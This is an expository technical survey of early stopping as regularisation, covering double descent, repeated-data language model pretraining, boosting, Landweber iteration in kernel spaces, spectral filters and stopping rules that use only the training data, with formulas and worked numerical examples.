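In Prechelt's experiments, the minima after the first rise were only slightly better, if at all. Double descent is a more serious problem, because the better minimum may come only after a long and obvious period of overfitting. Stephenson and Lee note that a typical patience rule would probably find only the first minimum. Reed and Marks's advice to train until the network is clearly overfitting does not help, because clear overfitting comes before the second fall.

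The advice still works if the labels are very noisy, and does little harm if they are clean, because the error then never rises for long enough to trigger the rule. It fails at intermediate noise levels. Users rarely know how many of their labels are wrong, so it is safest to complete a long run and keep the weights with the lowest validation error. When runs last thousands of epochs, the improvement may not justify the extra computation.

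Double descent is consistent with the finding that large networks can be stopped early. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the peak in error at a certain network size often disappears when training stops at each network's best point, though they found one exception. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar regularisation may explain why studies of increasingly large language models generally show no such peak.

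### Language models that read the same text repeatedly

Developers of language models long had little need for early stopping in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, because they had enough text to use most of it only once, but that is changing. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3 per cent. Developers who run out of new text have to repeat the old. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found that a few repetitions are nearly as good as new text but that the benefit then declines sharply.

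Kim and colleagues used only 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) but placed no limit on computation. With standard settings, a model with 300 million weights got worse after too many passes through the text. Even with the best number of passes for each model size, a tenfold increase in size improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

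With stronger, suitably chosen weight decay, the loss instead fell steadily as the models grew. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model with standard weight decay. Early stopping and weight decay have similar effects in linear problems, but here choosing the number of epochs was a poor substitute for stronger weight decay.

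Kim and colleagues, however, fixed the number of epochs in advance instead of stopping runs partway. They tried only powers of two and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. After 8 epochs of a 16-epoch run, the learning rate is still high, so the network differs from one produced by a complete 8-epoch run. A validation curve from a single run therefore does not show how well a shorter run would have done.

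Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, used a constant learning rate and no weight decay, so their curves are closer to those of the 1990s. They trained a model with 85 million weights on 10 to 100 million tokens. The validation loss reached its minimum after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling.

They then varied the model from 11 million to 680 million weights, with 100 million tokens of text. The best stopping point moved from 21 epochs for the smallest model to 6 for the largest, and the larger models generally reached a lower minimum. This agrees with Caruana, Lawrence and Giles's finding that a network with more weights than it seems to need does little harm if training stops in time. It fits less well with Kim and colleagues' result for their 1.4-billion-weight model, which had a similar number of weights per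 token. The different learning-rate schedules may explain the discrepancy.

Yang and colleagues describe the validation curve as U-shaped and report no second fall. Their longest runs lasted about 100 epochs, compared with thousands in the image experiments, so a second fall might still appear with longer training.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models also delays the best stopping point. The models share part of their error, but another part differs from model to model, and averaging $E$ models divides its contribution by $E$. In the theory of Yang and colleagues, which describes a much simpler linear model, this second part grows late in training as the square root of the training time $t$. In one case, the rest of the error falls towards a constant as $1/t$. The total above that constant is then

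$$\frac{D}{t} + \frac{H\sqrt{t}}{E},$$

where $D$ and $H$ are positive constants. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best stopping time proportional to $E^{2/3}$, so four models should train about 2.5 times as long as one. In their language models, the delay was smaller. The fitted exponent was 0.27, which means about 1.5 times as long for four models. Kim and colleagues also found that large ensembles do best if each model trains for longer and with less weight decay than it would need on its own.

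Other researchers try to make repetition less harmful. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) proposes dropping selected tokens during training. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) alters the text between repetitions, which imitates diffusion language models. Diffusion models learn to reconstruct corrupted text, and they resist overfitting much better than standard models because they see each passage in many versions.

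The limits found in pretraining do not apply to every later stage of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling* examines fine-tuning a pretrained model on long worked solutions to problems. With the same number of updates, many passes through a small set of solutions can work better than one pass through a larger set.

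## From boosting to Landweber iteration as a learning algorithm, 2003 to 2007

Users of boosting, like those of neural networks, have to decide when to stop. Boosting builds a predictor by adding up many simple ones, and the user chooses how many. The best-known version, AdaBoost, sorts examples into two classes. Each round adds a simple classifier, such as a threshold on a single input, that does well on a weighted training set, in which the examples that the current sum gets wrong count for more. A classifier with a weighted error of $\varepsilon$ gets the coefficient $\tfrac12\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, which is 0.69 for an error of 20 per cent and 0.20 for 40 per cent. The sign of the sum gives the predicted class.

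Early users found AdaBoost surprisingly resistant to overfitting. Bartlett and Traskin (2007), in *AdaBoost is Consistent*, recount that the test error often kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. But much longer experiments, and theoretical examples that Wenxin Jiang published in 2002, showed that AdaBoost eventually overfits. Users therefore had to stop it at some point, but they had no theory for choosing when.

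### Fitting the residuals again and again

In *Boosting with the L2-Loss* (2002, published in a journal in 2003), Bühlmann and Yu analysed a version of boosting for squared error, which they call L2Boost. It fits the data with a simple method, called the learner, then repeatedly computes the residuals, fits them with the same learner, and adds the result to the previous fit. The statistician John Tukey had proposed fitting the residuals just once in this way in 1977, under the name "twicing".

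Suppose the learner is a heavy smoother that recovers 30 per cent of a slow wave in the data and 5 per cent of a fast one. After the first fit, 70 per cent of the slow wave is still in the residuals. The second fit recovers 30 per cent of that, which brings the total to 51 per cent. After ten fits, their sum contains 97 per cent of the slow wave and 40 per cent of the fast one.

In general, if a linear learner multiplies component $i$ of the data by $\lambda_i$, then $t$ fits recover the fraction $1 - (1 - \lambda_i)^t$. This is the filter factor of Landweber iteration, with $\lambda_i$ in place of $\omega\sigma_i^2$. For $m$ training examples with fixed inputs and noise of variance $s^2$, the mean squared error is

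$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mu_i^2(1-\lambda_i)^{2t} \;+\; \frac{s^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - (1-\lambda_i)^t\right]^2,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the component of the true function in direction $i$. The first sum is the squared bias, which falls exponentially with the number of fits. The variance rises, but by less and less. In a direction with $\lambda_i = 0.3$, it reaches 94 per cent of its final value after ten fits, and another ten fits add only 5 percentage points. In ordinary regression, by contrast, every additional variable adds the full $s^2/m$.

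This partly explains why boosting overfits so slowly. In a simulation with 100 examples and a noise variance of 2, the mean squared error after about 760 rounds was 1.09, far below its limit of 2. In the limit, the boosted fit reproduces the training data exactly, including the noise, so Bühlmann and Yu advise against boosting to convergence. Wang, Venkatesh and Judd had published essentially the same two sums in 1994, for networks with fixed hidden units, although Bühlmann and Yu wrote that such a trade-off "has not been seen in the literature".

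The formula also shows when boosting is worthwhile. Bühlmann and Yu prove that it improves on a single fit if, in every direction that the learner does not fit completely,

$$\frac{\mu_i^2}{s^2} > \frac{1}{(1-\lambda_i)^2} - 1.$$

For a weak learner with $\lambda_i = 0.1$, the squared signal has to exceed only 0.23 times the noise variance, compared with three times for $\lambda_i = 0.5$. If the learner is too flexible, the first fit already contains too much noise, and boosting makes the result worse.

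### The best rate for splines

Bühlmann and Yu then took smoothing splines as learners. A smoothing spline is a curve fitted by least squares with a penalty on its roughness. They kept the penalty fixed and varied only the number of rounds. If the penalty applies to the $a$-th derivative of the curve, and the true function has $b \ge a$ derivatives (the last one square-integrable), then a number of rounds of order $m^{2a/(2b+1)}$ gives a mean squared error of order

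$$m^{-2b/(2b+1)}.$$

This is the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which any method's worst-case error can shrink for functions of this smoothness.

Cubic splines penalise the second derivative. With 1,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the theorem gives about 250 rounds if the target has two derivatives and about 50 if it has three. Bühlmann and Yu describe boosted splines as adapting to unknown smoothness. The same fixed learner can reach the best rate for any smoothness $b \ge a$, but only if the user picks a number of rounds that depends on $b$, which the user cannot determine from a finite set of noisy data.

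In practice, they recommend choosing the number of rounds by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and predicts each from a fit to the other four. On 330 measurements of ozone in Los Angeles, this choice gave an error 1.6 per cent above that of the best number of rounds. In a harder simulation, with 100 inputs and 200 examples, the error was 11 per cent above the best. Their rate theorem does not cover a number of rounds chosen by cross-validation.

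Early stopping also did not always beat choosing a penalty. In simulations with one input and 1,000 examples, boosting with the best number of rounds had an error 12 per cent lower than that of the best smoothing spline, but with ten examples its error was 28 per cent higher. With ten examples, even the unboosted learner was too flexible.

### Consistency of stopped boosting

Researchers first asked whether stopping AdaBoost early could work at all. The Bayes error is the lowest misclassification rate that any rule can achieve, and it is above zero if the same input can occur with either label. A procedure is consistent if its misclassification rate approaches the Bayes error as the number of examples grows.

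Jiang (2004), in *Process Consistency for AdaBoost*, proved that for each sample size there is a number of rounds at which AdaBoost comes close to the Bayes error, even when running it forever would not. His conditions require that the odds of the two labels vary continuously with the inputs, which rules out problems where some inputs determine the label with certainty. The proof gives no formula for the number of rounds. Jiang writes only that a number growing very slowly with the sample size will presumably work.

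Zhang and Yu (2005), in *Boosting with Early Stopping*, gave a practical rule for boosting with restricted step sizes. The limits $h_j$ on the step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the steps together can reach any target, but their squares must have a finite sum, which prevents large oscillations. The choice $h_j = 1/(j+1)$ satisfies both conditions. The user must stop before the total step length becomes too large for the sample.

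Zhang and Yu also give a rate for logistic loss, which measures the quality of predicted probabilities. With steps of at most $1/\sqrt{m}$ and a total step length of $\beta$, their bound on the excess loss contains one term that grows as $\beta/\sqrt{m}$ and another that shrinks roughly as $1/\beta$. The two balance when $\beta$ is about $m^{1/4}$, and the excess loss is then of order $m^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 examples, again ignoring constants, this means steps of 0.01 up to a total length of 10, or 1,000 rounds. The rule depends only on the sample size, but Zhang and Yu say the bound is likely to be suboptimal in practice.

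Bartlett and Traskin later proved that the original AdaBoost, without restricted steps, is consistent if it stops after $m^{1-\epsilon}$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $\epsilon$ is any fixed value between 0 and 1. For 10,000 examples, this allows 100 rounds ($\epsilon = 0.5$) as well as about 4,000 ($\epsilon = 0.1$). The proof shows that stopping can work in the limit, but gives little guidance on when to stop for a particular data set.

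### Kernel spaces

In *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) returned to squared error. They extended the analysis from splines with fixed inputs to randomly drawn inputs and a general class of function spaces, the reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces (kernel spaces).

A kernel $K(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-a\|x-x'\|^2}$ equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Fixing one input at $x_i$ gives a function of the other, written $K_{x_i}$, which for the Gaussian kernel is a bump centred on $x_i$. The kernel space contains all weighted sums of these functions and the limits of sequences of such sums. Each function in the space has a norm, which is typically larger for functions that vary more sharply.

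The "reproducing" property is that the value of a function at a point equals its inner product with the bump at that point, $f(x) = \langle f, K_x\rangle$. Two functions that are close in norm therefore have similar values everywhere. The property also gives the gradient of the training error a simple form, in which each example contributes a multiple of its own bump. Starting from zero, gradient descent with step size $\gamma$ is

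$$\hat f_{t+1} = \hat f_t + \frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(y_i - \hat f_t(x_i)\big)K_{x_i}.$$

Each step adds a bump at every training input, with a height proportional to the residual there. For example, if two inputs have a similarity of 0.5 and outputs of 1 and 0, and the step size is 1, the first step adds a bump of height 0.5 at the first input, which gives predictions of 0.5 and 0.25. The residuals are now 0.5 and $-0.25$. The second step adds bumps with half these values as heights, and the predictions become 0.69 and 0.25. With further steps, the predictions converge to 1 and 0. Yao and colleagues regard the iteration as a form of L2Boost in which the bumps are the simple predictors.

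### The sample path and the population path

To find out when to stop, they compare this iteration with one that nobody can run. Let $g(x)$ be the average output at input $x$, which is the function to be learned. With unlimited data, the average over the examples would become an average over the whole distribution of inputs, $\rho$, and the iteration would be

$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \gamma L_K(g - f_t), \qquad (L_K f)(x') = \int K(x', x) f(x)\,d\rho(x).$$

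They call the sequence $f_t$ the population iteration and the computable sequence $\hat f_t$ the sample iteration. Both start at zero and then drift apart. The population path converges to $g$, provided that functions in the kernel space can approximate it, while the sample path usually converges to a function that overfits. With errors measured as root mean squares over the inputs, the triangle inequality gives

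$$\|\hat f_t - g\| \le \|\hat f_t - f_t\| + \|f_t - g\|.$$

The gap between the paths is the sample error, which corresponds to the variance. The distance from the population path to the target is the approximation error, which corresponds to the bias.

How fast the approximation error falls depends on the smoothness of the target. Let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $L_K$, the factors by which it multiplies its characteristic directions. Yao and colleagues measure it much as in the convergence result for the discrepancy principle: the component of $g$ in direction $i$ equals $\lambda_i^r$ times the component of some function of norm at most $R$, so a larger $r$ means a smoother target. If the step size is 1 and the kernel never exceeds 1, the fraction $(1-\lambda_i)^t$ of each component is still missing after $t$ steps. The approximation error is therefore at most $R$ times the largest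 value of

$$(1-\lambda)^t\lambda^r \le e^{-\lambda t}\lambda^r.$$

The right-hand side is largest at $\lambda = r/t$, where it equals $(r/e)^r\,t^{-r}$. The approximation error thus shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-r}$.

They prove a bound on the sample error that grows as $t/\sqrt{m}$. Roughly, each step replaces the true average with an average over $m$ random examples, which typically introduces an error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the bound allows for these errors accumulating from step to step.

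The best compromise makes the two bounds equal. Setting $t/\sqrt{m} = t^{-r}$ gives $t^{r+1} = m^{1/2}$, and hence the stopping rule

$$t^* = m^{1/(2r+2)},$$

rounded up to a whole number. The total error is then of order $m^{-r/(2r+2)}$. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $r = 1$, the rule stops after $10{,}000^{1/4} = 10$ steps. Both terms equal 0.1 at that step, apart from constants. With sixteen times as many examples, the rule would allow 20 steps, and both terms would be half as large.

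The constants matter at this sample size. For outputs between $-1$ and 1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, the full bounds at step 10 add up to about $0.93 + 0.07R$. Always predicting zero has an error of at most 1, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. For $R = 1$, the sum of these full bounds is lowest at step 3. The theorem therefore describes how the stopping time should grow with the sample size but does not identify the best step for a particular data set. The rule also requires $r$, which users do not know.

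Yao and colleagues also considered step sizes that shrink as $1/(t+1)^\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. This raises the stopping time to $m^{1/((2r+2)(1-\theta))}$ without changing the rate. With $\theta = 1/2$, the example needs 100 steps instead of 10. Shrinking the steps only slows the procedure down, and the regularisation comes entirely from stopping.

### How learning differs from a classical inverse problem

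The name Landweber appears in their paper because both paths are Landweber iterations. The sample path solves the equation that sets the values of $f$ at the training inputs equal to the outputs. The population path solves

$$I_K f = g,$$

where $I_K$ takes a function in the kernel space to the same function, now measured by its mean square rather than its kernel norm. An equation whose operator leaves the function unchanged may look trivial, but it is ill-posed. A rapidly oscillating function can have a tiny mean square and a huge kernel norm, so a small change in $g$ can cause a large change in the solution.

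Researchers in Genoa had been working towards this formulation for several years. In *Learning, Regularization and Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2004), Rosasco, Caponnetto and colleagues wrote that, despite many known connections, there had been no formal evidence that learning from examples is an inverse problem. In 2005, De Vito and colleagues linked the consistency of a learning method to the stability of a regularised solution by studying the sample and population equations together. Unlike Wang and colleagues a decade earlier, Yao and colleagues cite both the statistical and the inverse-problem literature, including Wahba's 1987 chapter and Fleming's 1990 paper on the equivalence of stopping and penalties.

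They also warn against carelessly applying results about inverse problems to learning. Because the training inputs are random, the operator that the algorithm uses is only a noisy version of $L_K$, and the two generally have different characteristic directions. The gap between the paths therefore can't be analysed separately in each direction, as was done to derive the filter factors.

The target may also lie outside the kernel space, in which case the equation $I_K f = g$ has no solution. For example, all functions in the space of a Gaussian kernel are extremely smooth, so the space contains no target with a kink, although its functions can approximate such a target as closely as desired. Under the smoothness assumption, targets with $r \ge 1/2$ lie inside the space, and those with a smaller $r$ may not.

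When the target is outside the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the population path diverges in the kernel norm but still converges to $g$ in mean square. Landweber's 1951 theorems already allowed for something similar. Mean-square convergence is enough for prediction, and Yao and colleagues' bound holds for every $r > 0$.

### Saturation

Yao and colleagues thought the main theoretical advantage of early stopping over Tikhonov regularisation was that it can exploit very smooth targets. With penalty weight $\alpha$, Tikhonov regularisation leaves a fraction $\alpha/(\lambda+\alpha)$ of the component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ unrecovered, so even a component with eigenvalue 1 loses about a fraction $\alpha$ of its size. Making the target smoother than $r = 1$ therefore does not make the worst-case bias shrink faster than $\alpha$, which is the saturation mentioned earlier.

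The table compares the largest possible bias of the two methods when $R = 1$ and the eigenvalues may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The penalty weight is $\alpha = 1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

| Smoothness $r$ | Tikhonov, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Tikhonov, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Landweber, $t = 10$ | Landweber, $t = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.158 | 0.050 | 0.134 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.035 | 0.0037 |
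| 2 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0045 | 0.00005 |

For Tikhonov regularisation, the rows for $r = 1$ and $r = 2$ are identical. For Landweber iteration, ten times as many steps reduce the bias about tenfold when $r = 1$ and about 85-fold when $r = 2$.

The benefit of this also depends on the variance. The best rate then known for Tikhonov regularisation was $m^{-1/3}$, for all targets with $r \ge 1$. Yao and colleagues proved a rate for early stopping that approaches $m^{-1/2}$ for very smooth targets, but it is only $m^{-1/4}$ at $r = 1$ and is faster than $m^{-1/3}$ only when $r > 2$. Their constants also grow rapidly with $r$.

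### Reaching the optimal rate

Yao and colleagues acknowledged that their rate was not the best possible. Without further assumptions about how fast the eigenvalues decay, the optimal rate is

$$m^{-r/(2r+1)},$$

compared with their $m^{-r/(2r+2)}$. They identified the bound on the sample error as the part that needed improvement.

That bound overstates the error, as the case of fixed inputs shows. The variance is $s^2/m$ times the sum of the squared filter factors. Each filter factor is at most 1 and at most $t\lambda_i$, so its square is at most $t\lambda_i$. If the kernel never exceeds 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, and the sum of the squares is at most $t$. The root mean squared sample error is therefore at most $s\sqrt{t/m}$, which at step 10 with 10,000 examples is about 0.03 times the noise level. The general bound, without its constant, gives 0.1. Balancing $\sqrt{t/m}$ against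 $t^{-r}$ gives a stopping time of $m^{1/(2r+1)}$ and the optimal rate.

With random inputs, this argument fails because the sample operator and $L_K$ have different directions. To address this, De Vito, Rosasco and Verri (2006), in *Spectral Methods for Regularization in Learning Theory*, added a condition to those used for inverse problems, requiring that a small change in the operator cause only a limited change in the regularised solution. Many classical methods satisfy this condition, but the resulting rates were not the best available.

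In *On Regularization Algorithms in Learning Theory*, Bauer, Rosasco and Pereverzev (2007) obtained the optimal rate for targets inside the kernel space. They divided the error differently and used operator monotonicity to bound how much a fractional power of an operator changes when the operator changes, even if the two versions share no eigenvectors. Yao and colleagues, who knew of this result when they published, explain that this way of dividing the error requires $r \ge 1/2$, and they leave the optimal rate for targets outside the space as an open problem.

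The next table shows the difference for 10,000 examples, without constants.

| Smoothness $r$ | Steps, Yao and colleagues | Error | Steps for the optimal rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 22 | 0.22 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 22 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.046 | 7 | 0.025 |

The earlier rule stops too soon, most of all for rough targets, because it assumes that the noise accumulates faster than it does.

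### A common treatment of spectral filters

Once learning had been formulated as an inverse problem, other regularisation methods for inverse problems could serve as learning algorithms. *Spectral Algorithms for Supervised Learning* (Lo Gerfo, Rosasco and colleagues, 2007) described five of them as filters on the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the kernel matrix divided by $m$, the number of training examples. Each method's filter determines how much the eigenvector for each $\lambda$ contributes to the solution. A method's qualification is the smoothness $r$ of the target function beyond which the method saturates, meaning that further smoothness no longer improves its error bound.

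| Method | Filter factor | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Tikhonov regularisation | $\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ | 1 |
| Landweber iteration, $t$ steps | $1-(1-\lambda)^t$ | unlimited |
| Spectral cut-off | 1 if $\lambda \ge \alpha$, otherwise 0 | unlimited |
| Iterated Tikhonov, $q$ rounds | $1-\left(\alpha/(\lambda+\alpha)\right)^q$ | $q$ |
| $\nu$-method, $t$ steps | a polynomial of degree $t$ | $\nu$ |

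Statisticians know spectral cut-off as principal component regression. The $\nu$-method is an accelerated version of Landweber iteration with a user-chosen parameter $\nu$. It needs only about the square root of the number of steps that Landweber iteration takes.

Iterated Tikhonov regularisation repeatedly fits the residuals with the same penalty, so it is L2Boost with Tikhonov regularisation as the learner. Each additional round raises the qualification by 1. A smoothing spline is a Tikhonov method, so this explains how Bühlmann and Yu's boosted splines could exploit smoothness in the target beyond what the spline's penalty allows for.

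As the sample grew in a simulation with a rough target, Tikhonov regularisation and spectral cut-off improved at the same rate. When the target was a sine curve, which Lo Gerfo and colleagues regarded as much smoother, spectral cut-off improved faster, as the theory of saturation predicts. They found the effect much harder to spot on real data.

They also compared the five methods on 13 standard classification data sets, using five-fold cross-validation to choose the penalty or the number of steps. Most error rates were close, but Landweber iteration was less reliable. On one set of DNA sequences, it misclassified 14.7 per cent of the test examples, compared with 10.8 per cent for the $\nu$-method. The $\nu$-method took 72 steps, which should correspond to roughly 5,000 Landweber steps, but cross-validation chose only 816 for Landweber iteration. Landweber iteration may therefore have stopped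 too early in this case.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Solving the equations for one penalty weight with $m$ training examples takes on the order of $m^3$ operations, while each Landweber step takes $m^2$ and yields the solution for another stopping time. With 10,000 examples and 10 steps, early stopping needs about a thousandth of the operations. But the saving disappears when there are more steps than examples. On an image data set with 1,300 training examples, Lo Gerfo and colleagues used 7,109 Landweber steps, which took several times as much arithmetic as solving the equations once.

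## Stopping rules computed from the training data alone

The stopping times of Bühlmann and Yu and of Yao and colleagues depend on the unknown smoothness of the target, and a validation set takes examples away from training. Since the 2010s, statisticians have developed stopping rules that require neither knowledge of the smoothness nor a validation set.

### A rule based on the kernel matrix

Raskutti and colleagues proposed such a rule for gradient descent in a kernel space. The user computes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the kernel matrix divided by the number of examples $m$, estimates the noise variance $s^2$, and keeps a running sum $\eta_t$ of the step sizes. Training continues for as long as

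$$\frac{s^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min(1,\eta_t\lambda_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{4e^2\,\eta_t}.$$

The left side, which grows with every step, is an upper bound on the variance because no filter factor exceeds either 1 or $\eta_t\lambda_i$. The right side shrinks with every step and represents the squared bias. If the target's kernel norm is at most 1, the squared bias is at most $1/(2e\eta_t)$. The rule uses this bound divided by another $2e$, or about 5.4.

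Their example uses 100 evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, a V-shaped target $|x - \tfrac12| - \tfrac12$, noise of variance 1 and a step size of 0.25. With the kernel $\min(x, x')$, whose functions have a square-integrable slope, the largest eigenvalue is 0.41 and the others sum to 0.10. The two sides of the inequality are 0.0124 and 0.0135 at step 10, and 0.0126 and 0.0123 at step 11, so the rule stops at step 10. With 800 inputs it would stop at step 49.

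Raskutti and colleagues plotted a run with a single draw of the noise, in which the prediction error was lowest by about step 20, both with this kernel and with a Gaussian one. Averaged over many draws, the error with the first kernel is lowest near step 90, at 0.020, compared with 0.033 at step 10. The extra factor of 5.4 therefore makes the rule stop too early in this example.

### Before, at and after the stop

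For fixed inputs, Raskutti and colleagues prove three results, the first two of which hold with high probability:

- At every step up to the stop, the mean squared error at the training inputs is at most $4/(e\eta_t)$.
- At the stop, the error is within a constant factor of the best possible rate for many kernels.
- After the stop, the expected error is at least a quarter of the left side of the inequality. If all the eigenvalues are positive, this lower limit rises to $s^2/4$ as training continues.

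The first result guarantees that an upper bound on the error falls at each step, but the error itself may not. The bound is also loose for small samples. In the example with 100 points, it is 0.59 at step 10, while predicting zero everywhere gives an error of only 0.083.

If the eigenvalues decay as $i^{-2\beta}$, the error is of order $(s^2/m)^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. For the kernel in the example, $\beta = 1$, so eight times as many examples cut the error to about a quarter. Raskutti and colleagues prove the same rate for random inputs. They also prove similar guarantees for kernel ridge regression when the user chooses its penalty by nearly the same inequality.

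### The comparison with held-out data

They then compared their rule with two others on the V-shaped target, using 10 to 300 examples and 10,000 draws of the noise for each sample size. The first trained on half the examples and stopped when the error on the other half first rose. The second used Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which predicts the error from the training residual, the noise variance and the sum of the filter factors. For gradient descent, this estimate differs only by a constant from the corrected training error that Wang, Venkatesh and Judd proposed in 1994.

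With more than 50 examples, the new rule had a lower average error than either competitor. But the comparison favoured it. Both competitors stopped at the first rise in their estimates, which Prechelt had shown to be a poor way to use a jagged curve, and the target had a kernel norm of exactly 1, which satisfied the new rule's main assumption. Raskutti and colleagues acknowledge that the other two rules might be more robust when the target lies outside the assumed kernel space.

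The user does not need to know the noise variance in advance but has to estimate it. Raskutti and colleagues estimated it in their simulations with a method by Hall and Marron. Computing all the eigenvalues exactly takes on the order of $m^3$ operations, about as many as solving a ridge regression once, although faster approximations exist.

### Adapting to the smoothness of the target

The rule uses the training outputs only to estimate the noise. Two data sets with the same inputs and the same noise therefore get the same stopping time, even if one target is smooth and the other jagged. Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2017) point out in *Early stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation* that the stopping step is fixed once the input distribution is known.

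*Adaptive Stopping Rule for Kernel-based Gradient Descent Algorithms* (Chang and Lin, 2020) calls the rule "partially adaptive" for this reason. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the rule assumes a smoothness of $r = 1/2$. A smoother target would allow an earlier stop and a smaller error.

Their own rule is based on how much the estimate changes from one step to the next. As in the analysis by Yao and colleagues, the bias after $t$ steps is at most of order $t^{-r}$. The change in a single step has an extra factor of $\lambda$ in each component, so it is of order $t^{-r-1}$. Multiplying this change by $t$ gives a quantity that shrinks like the bias, and the user can compute it without knowing $r$. Training stops when this quantity falls to a multiple of an estimated bound on the variance.

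Chang and Lin prove that the rule reaches the optimal rate for targets inside the kernel space, and report that in simulations it stopped close to the best step. But the multiple in their theorem includes the fourth power of a logarithm, and that factor is about 1,100 at 95 per cent confidence, so applying the formula literally to a small data set would probably stop training almost immediately.

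### Other losses

These rules apply only to squared error. *Early stopping for kernel boosting algorithms* (Wei, Yang and Wainwright, 2018) extended the approach to other losses, including those of AdaBoost and LogitBoost, a version of boosting that predicts probabilities. With these losses the steps are not linear in the data, so there are no fixed filter factors for calculating bias and variance.

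Wei and colleagues instead measure how large a set of functions the algorithm can reach in $t$ steps, and how well functions in that set can match pure noise. From these they derive a critical radius $\rho$, the distance from the target at which the two balance. The user takes about $1/\rho^2$ steps and averages the estimates from all the steps. The squared error is then of order $\rho^2$, which is the best possible rate for many kernels.

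For the kernel $\min(x,x')$, the theoretical number of steps is proportional to $m^{2/3}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. In simulations with a similar kernel, Wei and colleagues compared stopping after $(7m)^{\kappa}$ steps for three values of $\kappa$. With 100 examples, $\kappa = 1/3$ means 9 steps, $\kappa = 2/3$ means 79 and $\kappa = 1$ means 700. For both squared error and LogitBoost, $\kappa = 2/3$ gave errors only slightly above those at the best stopping step. The other two values did much worse, and their errors shrank more slowly as the sample grew.

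The theory gives the exponent but not the factor of 7. For AdaBoost, the constants are far too large to use. The proof requires a bound on the slope of the loss, and Wei and colleagues' bound is at least $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

### The discrepancy principle with random noise

The discrepancy principle does use the outputs, but its classical form assumes that the noise has a fixed maximum size. If the $D$ components of the data have independent errors, each of variance $s^2$, the squared size of the noise is about $Ds^2$, so it grows with $D$. The optimal error rates also differ, as Blanchard and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper on Landweber iteration, so the classical results do not apply directly.

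The 2017 paper examines a simpler method, spectral cut-off (or truncated singular value decomposition), which fully recovers the first $k$ components and sets the rest to zero. Computing only the largest singular values, one at a time in descending order, takes much less computation than finding all of them, so a user would like to stop without computing the later ones. Generalised cross-validation in its usual form does not allow this, because it compares the estimates for all values of $k$.

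Let $B_k^2$ be the squared signal that remains in the data after $k$ components. The expected squared residual is

$$B_k^2 + (D-k)s^2.$$

The expected squared residual falls to $Ds^2$ exactly when the squared bias of the fitted data, $B_k^2$, equals their variance, $ks^2$. Stopping when the squared residual reaches $Ds^2$ therefore balances the two on average, and requires no knowledge of the signal's smoothness.

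In a single experiment, however, the squared residual varies randomly by about $\sqrt{2D}\,s^2$. With 10,000 components this is $141s^2$, so the residual cannot reliably reveal remaining signal smaller than that. The table shows the effect on three signals that Blanchard and colleagues simulated, with errors in units of $s^2$.

| Signal | Components at balance | Squared error of the fitted data | Random variation relative to that error |
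|---|---|---|---|
| Very smooth | 34 | 68 | 207% |
| Smooth | 316 | 632 | 22% |
| Rough | 1,356 | 2,712 | 5% |

The rule came close to the best possible error for the smooth and rough signals. For the very smooth signal, its root mean squared error was about twice the minimum. A smoother signal has a smaller error at the best stopping point, so random variation in the residual matters more.

### What no residual-based rule can do

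Blanchard and colleagues prove that when the best stopping point comes well before component $\sqrt{D}$, no rule that uses only the components recovered so far and the size of the residual can match it for every signal. A rule that does well on a very smooth signal must do badly on some other signal that starts in the same way.

Suppose there are 10,000 components, with singular values $1/\sqrt{i}$ as in the simulations. The first signal ends at component 43, and the second is identical except for an added contribution at component 60, which is ten times the noise in that component of the data. Anyone who looked at component 60 would notice the addition, but it raises the squared residual by only $100s^2$, less than the random variation of $141s^2$.

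The data before component 60 therefore do little to distinguish the two signals, so a rule's probability of stopping before component 60 can differ between them by at most about 28 percentage points. If it stops that early for the first signal in 90 per cent of experiments, it does so for the second in at least 62 per cent. Each time it does so for the second signal, it omits a component whose squared size is $100 \times 60 = 6{,}000$ in units of $s^2$, so its expected squared error is at least 3,700. Recovering all 60 components would give an error of only 1,830.

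Missing a component of this kind does less harm when the signal is rough. Noise alone contributes about 920,000 to the squared error after 1,356 components. A signal at component 1,400 that raises the squared residual by 141 has a squared size of about 197,000, so missing it adds about a fifth as much to the squared error as the noise does.

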